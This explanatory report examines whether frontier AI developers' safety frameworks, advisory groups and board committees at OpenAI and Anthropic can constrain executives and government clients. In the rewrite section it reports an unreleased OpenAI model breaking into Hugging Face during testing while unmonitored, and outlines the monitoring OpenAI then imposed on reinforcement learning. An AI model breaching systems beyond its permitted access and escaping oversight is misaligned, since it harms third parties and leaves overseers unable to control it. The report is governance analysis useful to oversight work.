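# Whether AI developers' internal safety approvals constrain executives and government clients

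## What is an internal safety approval, and when does it constrain anyone?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a developer puts a new model to use, some of its staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks, and judge whether the company's precautions are good enough. An internal safety approval, or sign-off, is their recorded judgment that the model may go ahead, often with conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others have published the policies behind these judgments, called safety frameworks. A framework sets out the safeguards required for each dangerous ability and names the people who decide.

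Employees give the approval, but the company's executives decide what happens to the model, and so do customers once they have it. Some customers are defence ministries and intelligence agencies, which run their own secure networks and answer to their own chain of command. Even a careful, well-documented approval can therefore fail to constrain executives or customers.

### The path from test to use

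OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a reasonably accurate picture of the steps in one company's approval process. OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so details may have changed.

Staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that signals the model may have reached a danger level. They test a version that almost never refuses a request, at its most powerful settings, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. Even then, they treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the automated tests leave doubt, experts can attack the model by hand or outside assessors can run longer studies. OpenAI has two danger levels. A "High" model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and the company must have safeguards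 in place before deploying it. A "Critical" model opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and the safeguards must be in place during development. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Staff put the results in a report on capabilities. If the model looks dangerous enough, they write a second report on safeguards, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the precaution against each, the evidence that the precaution works, and the risk that remains. A review group reads both reports. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leadership. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Because these options don't include outright refusal, a refusal at OpenAI takes the form of a condition,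 and any count of refusals has to include conditions.

Executives then make the framework's go/no-go decision and accept any remaining risk. A board committee oversees them and can demand information, and the board can reverse their decisions. The review can restart after customers begin using the model. OpenAI promises to re-examine the safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing, and to reassess a model if its conditions of use change so much that the earlier reports no longer apply.

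The reviewers can give or withhold approval only at the third of these steps, but others can bypass it at several. Before the tests, someone has to classify the release. OpenAI's process covers every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company, but it covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly significant gain in capability. The review group settles ambiguous cases, but only those that reach it, so a model that its team calls a small update may never be reviewed unless somebody questions that label. Later, executives can go ahead despite an objection, and a customer can use the model in ways that the reviewers never considered. The approval then remains valid, but it doesn't cover what the customer is doing.

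OpenAI went through the first half of this path publicly in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before deployment. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. Within days, test results had changed what staff were allowed to do, well before anyone had to decide whether to release the model.

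### Three kinds of deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, and who can still stop the model afterwards varies a good deal between deployments.

Developers wrote most of their rules for public release. The company usually runs the model on computers it controls, sees the traffic, and can withdraw the service. If it instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and the company cannot take them back.

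Companies use models internally before releasing them, and outsiders pay less attention to this stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Employees using a model internally can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same post. A model with that kind of access can do damage before any customer has seen it. OpenAI's written policies cover internal use less fully than public release. The *Preparedness Framework* covers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) used only inside the company when they substantially advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*,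 written to meet Californian and European law, covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets round human oversight. The November post states that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which allows a review but does not guarantee it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no separate stage for delivery to a government client, which would presumably count as external deployment. Yet an agency may want things that the public does not get, such as a model that refuses less, the right to train it further on secret data, or a copy on a classified network. The framework accepts "trust-based access" as a safeguard, meaning the claim that the particular people who get the model will not misuse it, which the company can support with special usage policies and customer-specific conditions. The safety case for a government client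 may then rest on a judgment about the client, which safety staff are poorly placed to make about a defence ministry. The framework also requires a new assessment when a significant change, such as allowing further training, makes the existing reports inapplicable. On a plain reading, approval of the public version does not cover an agency's version with the refusals and monitoring removed, but it is unclear whether anyone inside the company insists on that reading.

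OpenAI has built a control system that can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reported. If something goes wrong with a copy on a client's own servers, there is no such switch unless the developer and client have agreed to build one.

### Recommendation, veto and reversal

A recommendation is advice that the decision-maker may lawfully reject. Even a firmly worded objection is a recommendation if the chief executive may launch despite it. A veto is a right to stop a deployment, and the decision-maker cannot override it alone. If the chief executive can replace the veto holder without anyone else's agreement, the veto is in effect a recommendation.

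A board's right to reverse a decision works differently from either. Executives can launch without the board's consent, and the board steps in afterwards if it learns of the problem and cares enough to act. What it can still reverse depends on how the model was released. Directors can order the company to switch off a hosted service, though this would anger customers and lose revenue. They cannot recall published weights, and they would need the military's help to remove a copy from a military network.

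An override is a decision to go ahead despite a safety objection or without a required approval. Releasing a model to customers before its review is finished is an override, just as it is when executives release one over a written protest. Overrides that skip the approval are easier to miss because they leave no objection on file.

### Formal and real authority

These definitions describe rights, which are a poor guide to who controls a decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard treatment of this gap in economics, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. It argues that someone can have formal authority without real authority because of what the parties know.

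In the model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one project from several, or none. Some projects are so bad that neither would pick one blind. The boss can spend effort to find out which project suits her best, and succeeds with probability *E*. The subordinate can do the same for himself, and succeeds with probability *e*. If the boss finds out, she chooses her own favourite, whatever he proposes. If only he finds out, she accepts his proposal, since on average it is better for her than doing nothing. He therefore decides in a share (1 − *E*) × *e* of all cases, even though he has no right to decide. As an invented example, suppose a safety team knows the answer 80% of the time and the executive above it knows 20% of the time. The team then gets its way through information alone in 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of cases. If the executive learns enough to be informed 70% of the time, the figure drops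 to 24%.

How hard the boss investigates depends on what she stands to gain. Her favourite project would earn her a profit of *B*, and she can expect a fraction α of that profit, between 0 and 1, from the subordinate's favourite. If she stays ignorant and trusts him, she can expect α*eB*, whereas knowing for herself is worth *B*. She investigates until the cost of a little more effort equals the difference, (1 − α*e*)*B*. She therefore investigates more when the stakes are high and when she thinks his aims differ from hers.

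When a safety team's authority comes from knowing more than executives do, it is likely to be weakest in the cases that people wanted safety approvals for. Executives will tend to defer on routine releases, where little money is at stake and there is little disagreement. They have strong reason to inform themselves and decide on their own when the release is the flagship model, a competitor is close behind, and they have come to see the safety team as obstructive.

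The theory also fits a product launch imperfectly, in a way that does not favor the safety staff. It assumes that an uninformed boss does nothing unless someone gives her a proposal. An executive with a launch date already has a project, so if the reviewers are silent or uncertain, she will release it unless she is sufficiently afraid of what she does not know. For the same reason, time pressure could help or hurt the safety team. Aghion and Tirole argue that urgency strengthens a subordinate because the boss has no time to check his work, but it also gives a safety team less time to do that work.

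Two further results bear on the design of these arrangements. First, a subordinate puts more effort into gathering information when the boss cannot overrule him, because she can no longer discard what he learns. This is an argument for giving reviewers a real veto, though executives will strongly dislike the loss of control. Second, a boss may let the subordinate act but keep the right to step in later at a cost, much like a board that can reverse a launch. She intervenes only when the loss from leaving things alone exceeds the cost of intervening, so moderately bad decisions stand. Directors who wait for the finished documents are in an even weaker position. Aghion and Tirole remark that such directors usually have to approve the annual report without challenge.

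### A test of constraint

An approval constrains a leader only if a refusal changes what the leader would otherwise have done. This counterfactual test is the most useful measure if neither rights nor titles settle the matter. The change can be a cancellation, a delay, or a safeguard that the leader would have left out. The same test applies to government clients, with the added difficulty that a client refused by one developer may get what it wants from another.

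In a hypothetical company, executives plan 40 releases over several years, and safety staff object to 6. In 4 of those cases, the executives already wanted to wait, perhaps because the product was not ready. In the other 2, they wanted to go ahead; they gave way once and launched once. The objections therefore changed the executives' decision only once, although a simple count would show 5 releases held back after an objection.

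| Invented case | Planned releases | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff did not object | 34 | 0 |
| Staff objected, executives already wanted to wait | 4 | 4 |
| Staff objected, executives wanted to go ahead | 2 | 1 |

The company can truthfully announce that it heeded 5 of 6 objections, or 83%. But only 2 of those cases test whether anyone constrained the executives, and the release was stopped in 1 of them. Two cases is a very small sample. If the stopped release had gone ahead, the executives would have been constrained in neither case, and the company could still have reported a respectable 4 of 6.

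Applying the test to a real case requires knowing what executives intended before they heard the objection, and companies seldom publish that. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that reach its reviewers, along with the reviewers' decision and reasoning, and to publishing test results and its reasons for deploying a major model. Neither commitment covers what executives had planned before the review, so the company's pauses in 2026 are hard to interpret. OpenAI wrote in November that it was holding back models like GPT‑6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Executives could have written that whether they had wanted to launch and gave way to their safety staff or were alarmed themselves. The pause is good evidence that the company will forgo a release, but we can infer little from it about the reviewers' power.

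A record with no refusals is harder still to interpret. The reviewer may be weak, either lacking the information to object or no longer objecting because earlier objections went nowhere. Or the reviewer may be so credible that teams fix their models before the review because they expect a refusal otherwise. OpenAI's process encourages such early fixes, since staff are to start on safeguards as soon as a model appears likely to cross a danger threshold, before the reviewers have made any finding. An outsider would see the same record in both cases, such as 40 approvals for 40 releases.

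The history of each release before it reached the reviewers can help distinguish a strong reviewer from a weak one. If the reviewer is strong, that history should include launches delayed after an early test result, or features a team dropped because it did not expect them to be approved. Under a weak reviewer, plans should go through review largely unchanged. Even delays and dropped features are not conclusive evidence of a strong reviewer, because teams also fix dangerous models when they fear a lawsuit, a large customer's reaction, or press coverage, and they would have made those fixes without a safety reviewer.

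## Who may overrule a safety recommendation under the companies' own rules?

OpenAI's written rules have allowed its chief executive to overrule a safety recommendation since 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in 2024. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Governance, one of the four areas assessed, matters most here because a company can promise thorough tests and strict safeguards and still leave one executive free to disregard the results.

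OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their first frameworks in 2023 and have revised them since. OpenAI's revisions did not change the chief executive's power to decide, but they changed how much the board and staff learn about the decision. Anthropic's largest revision removed a promise to pause, which had limited what its executives could do after a bad safety finding.

### OpenAI's chief executive has the last word

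OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework, labelled "Beta", in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The default decision-maker on every question was "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assessed each case, and its chair sent the case to leadership with a draft of possible next steps. The board could reverse leadership's decisions.

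OpenAI kept this order in version 2 (April 2025), under which leadership "can approve or reject" the group's recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees those decisions.

Under both versions, leadership may also decide "without the SAG's participation" if the group has not made a recommendation, because the group does not have the ability to "filibuster", or hold up a decision by not finishing its review. This weakens the group's requests for more evidence, which would otherwise be its most useful tool. If the reviewers want three more weeks of tests and the launch is in one week, executives can launch without the tests and still comply with the framework.

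The group itself decides which doubtful cases fall under the framework, approves the threat models (descriptions of how an ability could lead to severe harm), and can call for in-depth tests. These powers shape what the company measures and may well influence undecided executives, but they do not let the group hold back a model that leadership wants to release.

Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would consult the board on these appointments, but the 2025 version omits this. Executives who find a reviewer obstructive can therefore let the term expire, which attracts much less attention than a dismissal.

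The table lists the decision rights in the two versions and in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules.

| | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The Preparedness team tests; the SAG weighs each case | Staff write the reports; the SAG judges the remaining risk | Staff test against risk tiers; outside experts may contribute |
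| Who recommends | The SAG, through its chair | The SAG | The SAG, and outside experts where "available and appropriate" |
| Who decides on deployment | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive or a delegate | As in April 2025 |
| Who may reverse the decision | The board | The board | As in April 2025; the Irish subsidiary's board oversees risk for EU purposes |
| Who may amend the text | Leadership, on the SAG's advice; the board can overrule | Leadership, on the SAG's advice; the board can reverse | Legal staff run the process; directors see material changes |
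| What the company must publish if leadership rejects a recommendation | Nothing specific | Its reasons for deploying a major model, but not the rejection | A report on the model's risks and safeguards, but not the rejection |

The May 2026 document appears to set a firmer limit. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI wrote, the model "is not deployed" unless further safeguards bring the risk down. The document also defines serious risk more broadly, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, compared with thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. But it refers to the April 2025 appendix for the details of who governs deployment. Under that appendix, the chief executive accepts any remaining risk, so the limit is strict only if the chief executive agrees that the model has exceeded it.

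### How an override can comply with the rules

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, staff scored each model from "low" to "critical" on several kinds of risk, before and after safeguards, and only a model that scored "medium" or below after safeguards could go to users. An executive who wanted to launch a "high" model had to get the score changed or openly break the rule. But executives also had the final say over changes to the scores, so the rule constrained them less than it appeared to. Restricting a model to "trusted parties", which could presumably include a government, could also lower its score. Still, anyone who compared a model's score with its launch could have seen if the rule had been broken.

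In 2025, OpenAI replaced the fixed limit with a judgment about safeguards. It may release a model with High capability once the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The advisory group is responsible for assessing whether they do, but if it finds them insufficient and the chief executive disagrees, the chief executive can launch the model and maintain that the company has kept its promise. An employee could fairly object that the assessment belongs to the group, and that a launch after an adverse finding is therefore a violation. However, OpenAI itself would investigate the complaint and choose the "appropriate and proportional corrective action".

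OpenAI had a reasonable case for the change. The old method reran the same capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, and OpenAI came to regard this as flawed. Refusals alone can make a model look harmless, so examining each safeguard separately makes more sense. The new method probably gives reviewers better information, but it also gives executives more room to disagree with them.

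If the group recommends a limited release and the chief executive orders a full one, the 2025 rules require the company to document the group's decision and reasoning, but the company has not promised to record why leadership disagreed. For a major launch, it must publish its reasons for deploying and other context that was "decisive" in the decision, though it may shorten or redact this to protect safety or intellectual property. The company might disclose the group's objection, but it could also describe the tests and safeguards accurately and leave the objection out.

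Employees are more likely than the public to find out whether a recommendation was overruled. They may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, and compare it with what the company released. In 2023 they had more access, because reports and decisions were to be visible inside the company, with redactions, even if no one asked.

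The board's position changed in the same direction. Under the first version, the advisory group's chair shared each case with the board when sending it to leadership, and directors also received a monthly report from the Preparedness team. OpenAI promised them the documents "without needing to proactively ask". The 2025 version gives the board's committee "visibility into processes" and lets it demand reports, but drops that promise. Staff may still send the documents unasked, but if they don't, a director has to suspect a problem before asking about it.

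OpenAI relaxed two other checks at the same time. In 2023 it promised that qualified, independent outsiders would audit its evaluations, at intervals set by the advisory group or when leadership or the board asked. In 2025 it promised outside testing of models only if it judged that a deployment warranted it, and only "when available and feasible". It also gave less priority to safety drills, which the first version recommended at least once a year, partly to test how well the organisation would withstand its own business pressures. OpenAI said it preferred to attack and assess its safeguards continuously. That may find more technical faults, but it doesn't give executives practice in cancelling a launch.

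OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July 2026 and divided the work on biological and cyber risks among other teams, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Russian technology site iXBT (2026). The first framework had made this dedicated team responsible for collecting evidence on extreme risks and sending it to the advisory group, leadership and the board. This mattered because the advisory group's influence depends on what it knows. The assessments continue, and specialists placed inside product or security teams may catch problems sooner, but they will also report to managers with other goals.

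### The rewrite of 2026

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which it said dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI said it was raising its standards more widely and not only reacting to the breach.

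New rules took effect before any new framework did. OpenAI began requiring a form of monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models. The monitor samples every token, or fragment of text, that the model processes, and aims to flag worrying activity within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. Constantin also reported that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. If staff turn on monitoring only for models they already think are dangerous, they will leave a model unmonitored when they underestimate its danger.

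The monitoring rule is strict and expensive, which suggests that OpenAI takes it seriously. But the April 2025 text does not mention the rule, and it is unclear who may waive it or whether the advisory group would have to be told of a waiver.

OpenAI also rewrote its framework later than it had expected to. For a model with Critical cyber abilities, the April 2025 version required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not define that standard and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still using the existing framework when it rated Astra as Critical in September 2026, and it described the safeguards such a model required in the same announcement.

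OpenAI stopped a good deal of work in the meantime, but its August pause exempted any Astra work that met the stricter security requirements. Whether this was the promised halt depends on whether those requirements already counted as the missing standard, and that was for OpenAI to decide. The company may have set a demanding standard, but it did so when the model was nearly finished and it knew what the model could pass. If it had set the standard in 2025, its executives would have had much less room to fit the standard to the product.

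As of late November 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement framework. On 18 November it described several new practices, including safety cases, which are evidence-backed written arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also wants to train its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that these additions slow its releases.

The November post is weaker on decision rights than the April 2025 framework. The framework has the advisory group review every deployment it covers, while the post makes that review optional. OpenAI may have chosen the looser wording because the post also covers earlier stages, such as sandboxed research, where a full review each time would be excessive. Until a new framework appears, the safest assumption is that the April 2025 rules still apply and the chief executive still decides.

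### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the precautions each required, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic also created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to help put the policy into effect.

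A promise like Anthropic's original rule can constrain a chief executive without giving anyone a veto. Once staff find the precautions inadequate, the default is to stop, and an executive who wants to continue has to dispute the finding or break a public commitment. OpenAI's advisory group, by contrast, has to persuade an executive to stop. The chief executive may prevail under either arrangement, but continuing over staff objections would have been more awkward under Anthropic's original rule.

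The rule was somewhat flexible well before 2026. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered the case where a model needed the third level of safeguards before they were ready. The company would then "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could implement the full safeguards. This is sensible if the gap is a few days and the substitute is nearly as good, but it also meant that a missing safeguard did not necessarily lead to a pause.

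On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. According to the news site Semafor, an executive had told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that he or she preferred more flexible responses to commitments fixed in advance. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently voiced a similar worry, that no single company could slow development without help from regulators. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

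The argument against pausing alone is serious. If Anthropic stops and its competitors continue, companies that may be less careful will release equally dangerous models a little later, and Anthropic will lose some of its influence over the industry. A pause might then harm the company a great deal and reduce the total risk very little.

The objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. A company with a comfortable lead might well wait without a promise. One that is level with its rivals is under the most pressure to release early, and that is when the new policy lets it continue. Competitors can also reason the same way about Anthropic. If each company will stop only when it is well ahead, and several are close together, none will stop, even if all would prefer a general pause.

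The pledge may have been poor policy for a company acting alone, but dropping it still deprived people inside Anthropic of a public promise they could cite if they one day had to say that a model was not ready. They now have to convince executives that stopping is worthwhile, and those executives have publicly explained why it often isn't.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, and includes sections on publication, redactions and the selection of external reviewers. An external review could make it harder for executives to ignore an unfavourable finding, particularly if the review comes out before the model does. But executives can publish an unfavourable review and launch the model anyway, which a pause would not allow.

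### Amending the rule before the decision

Anthropic was able to drop its pledge without breaking it. A company that writes its own rules can change an inconvenient one before it applies and then comply fully with the new text, so researchers studying overrides would find no breach.

OpenAI's procedure makes it fairly easy to amend the rules. The advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through "the standard decision-making process". The chief executive therefore decides on amendments in the same way as on launches, and the board may step in afterwards. The 2023 version also required a proposal to include the evidence for and against it, but the later version dropped this requirement.

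Companies need to revise these documents because their first thresholds were partly guesses and an outdated rule can make reviewers spend time on the wrong danger. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that its estimates were speculative. But outsiders may not be able to tell a justified correction from a convenient one.

Under OpenAI's first framework, for example, a model could not be released to users if it still rated "high" for persuasion after safeguards, meaning that it was about as persuasive as someone able to change a country's politics. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide remedies, and it pointed to its usage policies and its investigations of influence operations. These reasons are respectable, but a finding that would have blocked a release in March 2025 would not have blocked one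 under the framework in May.

OpenAI returned to the subject a year later in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements. The document lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk category, but OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

Outsiders may learn of an amendment too late to object before the company acts on it. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its justification, within 30 days of making them. It also presents the changes to the board's safety committee and the directors of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but does not specify that they must see them in advance. In a hypothetical case, executives could loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model under the looser rule on 10 March, and publish the change on 31 March. They would have met the deadline,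 but the public would have learned of the new rule three weeks after the release. Requiring the company to publish changes 30 days before they take effect would slow it somewhat but would solve most of this problem.

Anthropic has revised its policy often. It went from version 1.0 to 2.2 between September 2023 and May 2025, and from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4, which took effect less than five months later, on 8 July. Such frequent revision makes the policy harder to rely on, because a reviewer who cites the rules in a dispute needs to know which version applied when the tests began and whether the executives can adopt another before the launch. It is weak evidence of bad faith, since some changes may clarify or tighten the rules.

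### Competitor clauses

Some rules allow companies to relax them. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in a capability area if another developer released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI had rigorously confirmed the facts. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework, presented this provision as a response to shifts among frontier developers.

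OpenAI may make this change only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and acknowledges the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

The reasoning rests on marginal risk, the danger that one more release adds to what is already there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40. Attackers will mostly go to the rival. OpenAI could then argue that lowering its own figure to 60 adds little danger, and its safeguards would still be stronger than the rival's. The clause would permit a drop of this size if OpenAI accepted the argument about overall risk.

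That argument is weaker if OpenAI's model is better at the task, cheaper, or available to far more people. It also depends on the rival's model staying on the market. If the rival tightens its safeguards, OpenAI's promise to remain more protective should require OpenAI to tighten its own. But the clause sets no date or procedure for restoring the old standard if the rival withdraws its model, and OpenAI's weakened safeguards might by then be the easiest to defeat.

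The public acknowledgment is the most valuable of the conditions because it would let outsiders see that the standard had been lowered and dispute the reasons. But competitors' releases also affect the process earlier and less visibly, when the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group takes into account the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have already crossed a threshold. Reviewers could therefore approve a safeguard partly because a similar model is already available elsewhere, without anyone formally lowering the requirement. It is unclear whether OpenAI would then have to announce anything.

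Anthropic also has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". At either company, a rival's release can therefore weaken safety staff's case for holding a model back, even when the model hasn't changed. The executives they are trying to persuade may also know more than the staff do about the rival's release and how well it is selling.

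## Can a board committee or a trust stop a chief executive?

When safety staff fail to persuade an executive, directors can still step in. OpenAI's board can reverse a launch or dismiss the chief executive, and at Anthropic a trust outside management picks most of the directors. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back in five days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

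In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled all of OpenAI, including the commercial arm that sold its products. Microsoft and other investors had put billions of dollars into that arm but had no say in who sat on the board. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, which they could do without anyone else's consent. They said he had not been consistently candid with them.

More of the directors' reasons came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then a director and the company's chief scientist, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times'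 *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Former directors said they had raised concerns about the company's safety processes, Courthouse News reported. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that Altman, asked whether he always told the truth, replied that there were surely times he had not. Musk owns a competing AI company and his lawyers chose many of these witnesses, so the testimony probably leans against Altman.

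The directors lost because Microsoft, employees and investors could put pressure on them after the vote. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Investors considered suing the board, according to a Reuters report cited in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of the company's later reorganisation. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

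Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign much more credible. Employees who resign en masse usually have to find other work, so a board might reasonably doubt that they will go. Once a rich company had promised to hire them all, they could carry on much as before under the same boss, and the directors risked being left in charge of a company with hardly any staff. Better information, the main source of real authority for Aghion and Tirole, would not have saved the directors, because however much they knew about Altman, their employees could still leave.

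The episode is an imperfect test of how a safety objection would fare, because the directors complained about Altman's candour rather than a particular model, and they gave staff little explanation. Employees who would resign over the loss of their chief executive might well tolerate a six-week delay to a product. Directors could therefore find it easier to delay one release than to dismiss a chief executive, although dismissal would still be their last resort if the chief executive ignored the delay.

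The dismissal also put the board's powers at risk. It set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Under the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024, the commercial company would have run its own operations and the nonprofit would have turned to charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have kept no more control than any minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain.

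### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions. Its first task was to review the company's safety processes within 90 days. The committee would be reviewing Altman's decisions, but he was also a member, Fortune (2024) reported, along with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman.

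In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and Seligman stayed on, and the fourth member was Paul Nakasone, a retired general. According to Fortune (2024), the committee's powers grew from making recommendations to delaying launches until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether the four members could act without the rest of the board. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, said the committee had the power to delay a release and did not mention the board.

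Two state attorneys general then strengthened the committee's position. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan and agreed not to oppose it on certain conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) list the terms. The table shows those that concern the committee.

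| Term of the 2025 agreements | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The SSC stays a committee of the nonprofit, outside the company | The nonprofit's board chooses the members, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board |
| A contract gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 board document that defines the SSC's powers |
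| The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's risk thresholds | The SSC does not have to publish its decisions or reasons |
| The SSC's chair has no seat on the company's board but may attend its meetings, and receives the safety information that its directors receive | The chair depends on what executives tell those directors, unless the nonprofit asks for more |
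| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns | OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" |
| California's attorney general gets advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority | The nonprofit must give notice but does not need consent, though the state could go to court |

The most valuable of these terms is the power to halt a model even if it meets the thresholds. If the SSC could act only on a breach of the company's safety framework, executives could limit its power by loosening the framework. The approval right also applies before a launch, unlike the board's right of reversal. On paper, the SSC therefore has a veto that the staff's Safety Advisory Group lacks.

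California and OpenAI must both consent in writing to end the agreement, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, because the committee's members owe their duties to the nonprofit's mission.

The committee's members have less protection. Neither attorney general's list of terms gives them a fixed period in office or limits the grounds for removing them. The nonprofit's directors can presumably change the committee's membership by an ordinary vote, and in late 2025 Altman and every other nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain warned that if these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's control would be "effectively meaningless".

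The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, but shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares at the time of the restructuring, so if it had opposed a removal, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their own votes to pass it. An SSC member removed from the company's board could apparently stay on the committee, since that seat belongs to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would give members who cared about the nonprofit's finances a reason to favour speed.

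The members' knowledge of the company's work matters as much as their rights. Company leadership briefs them on the safety evaluations for major releases, so most of their information comes from the executives they oversee. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired any staff to help them oversee the company.

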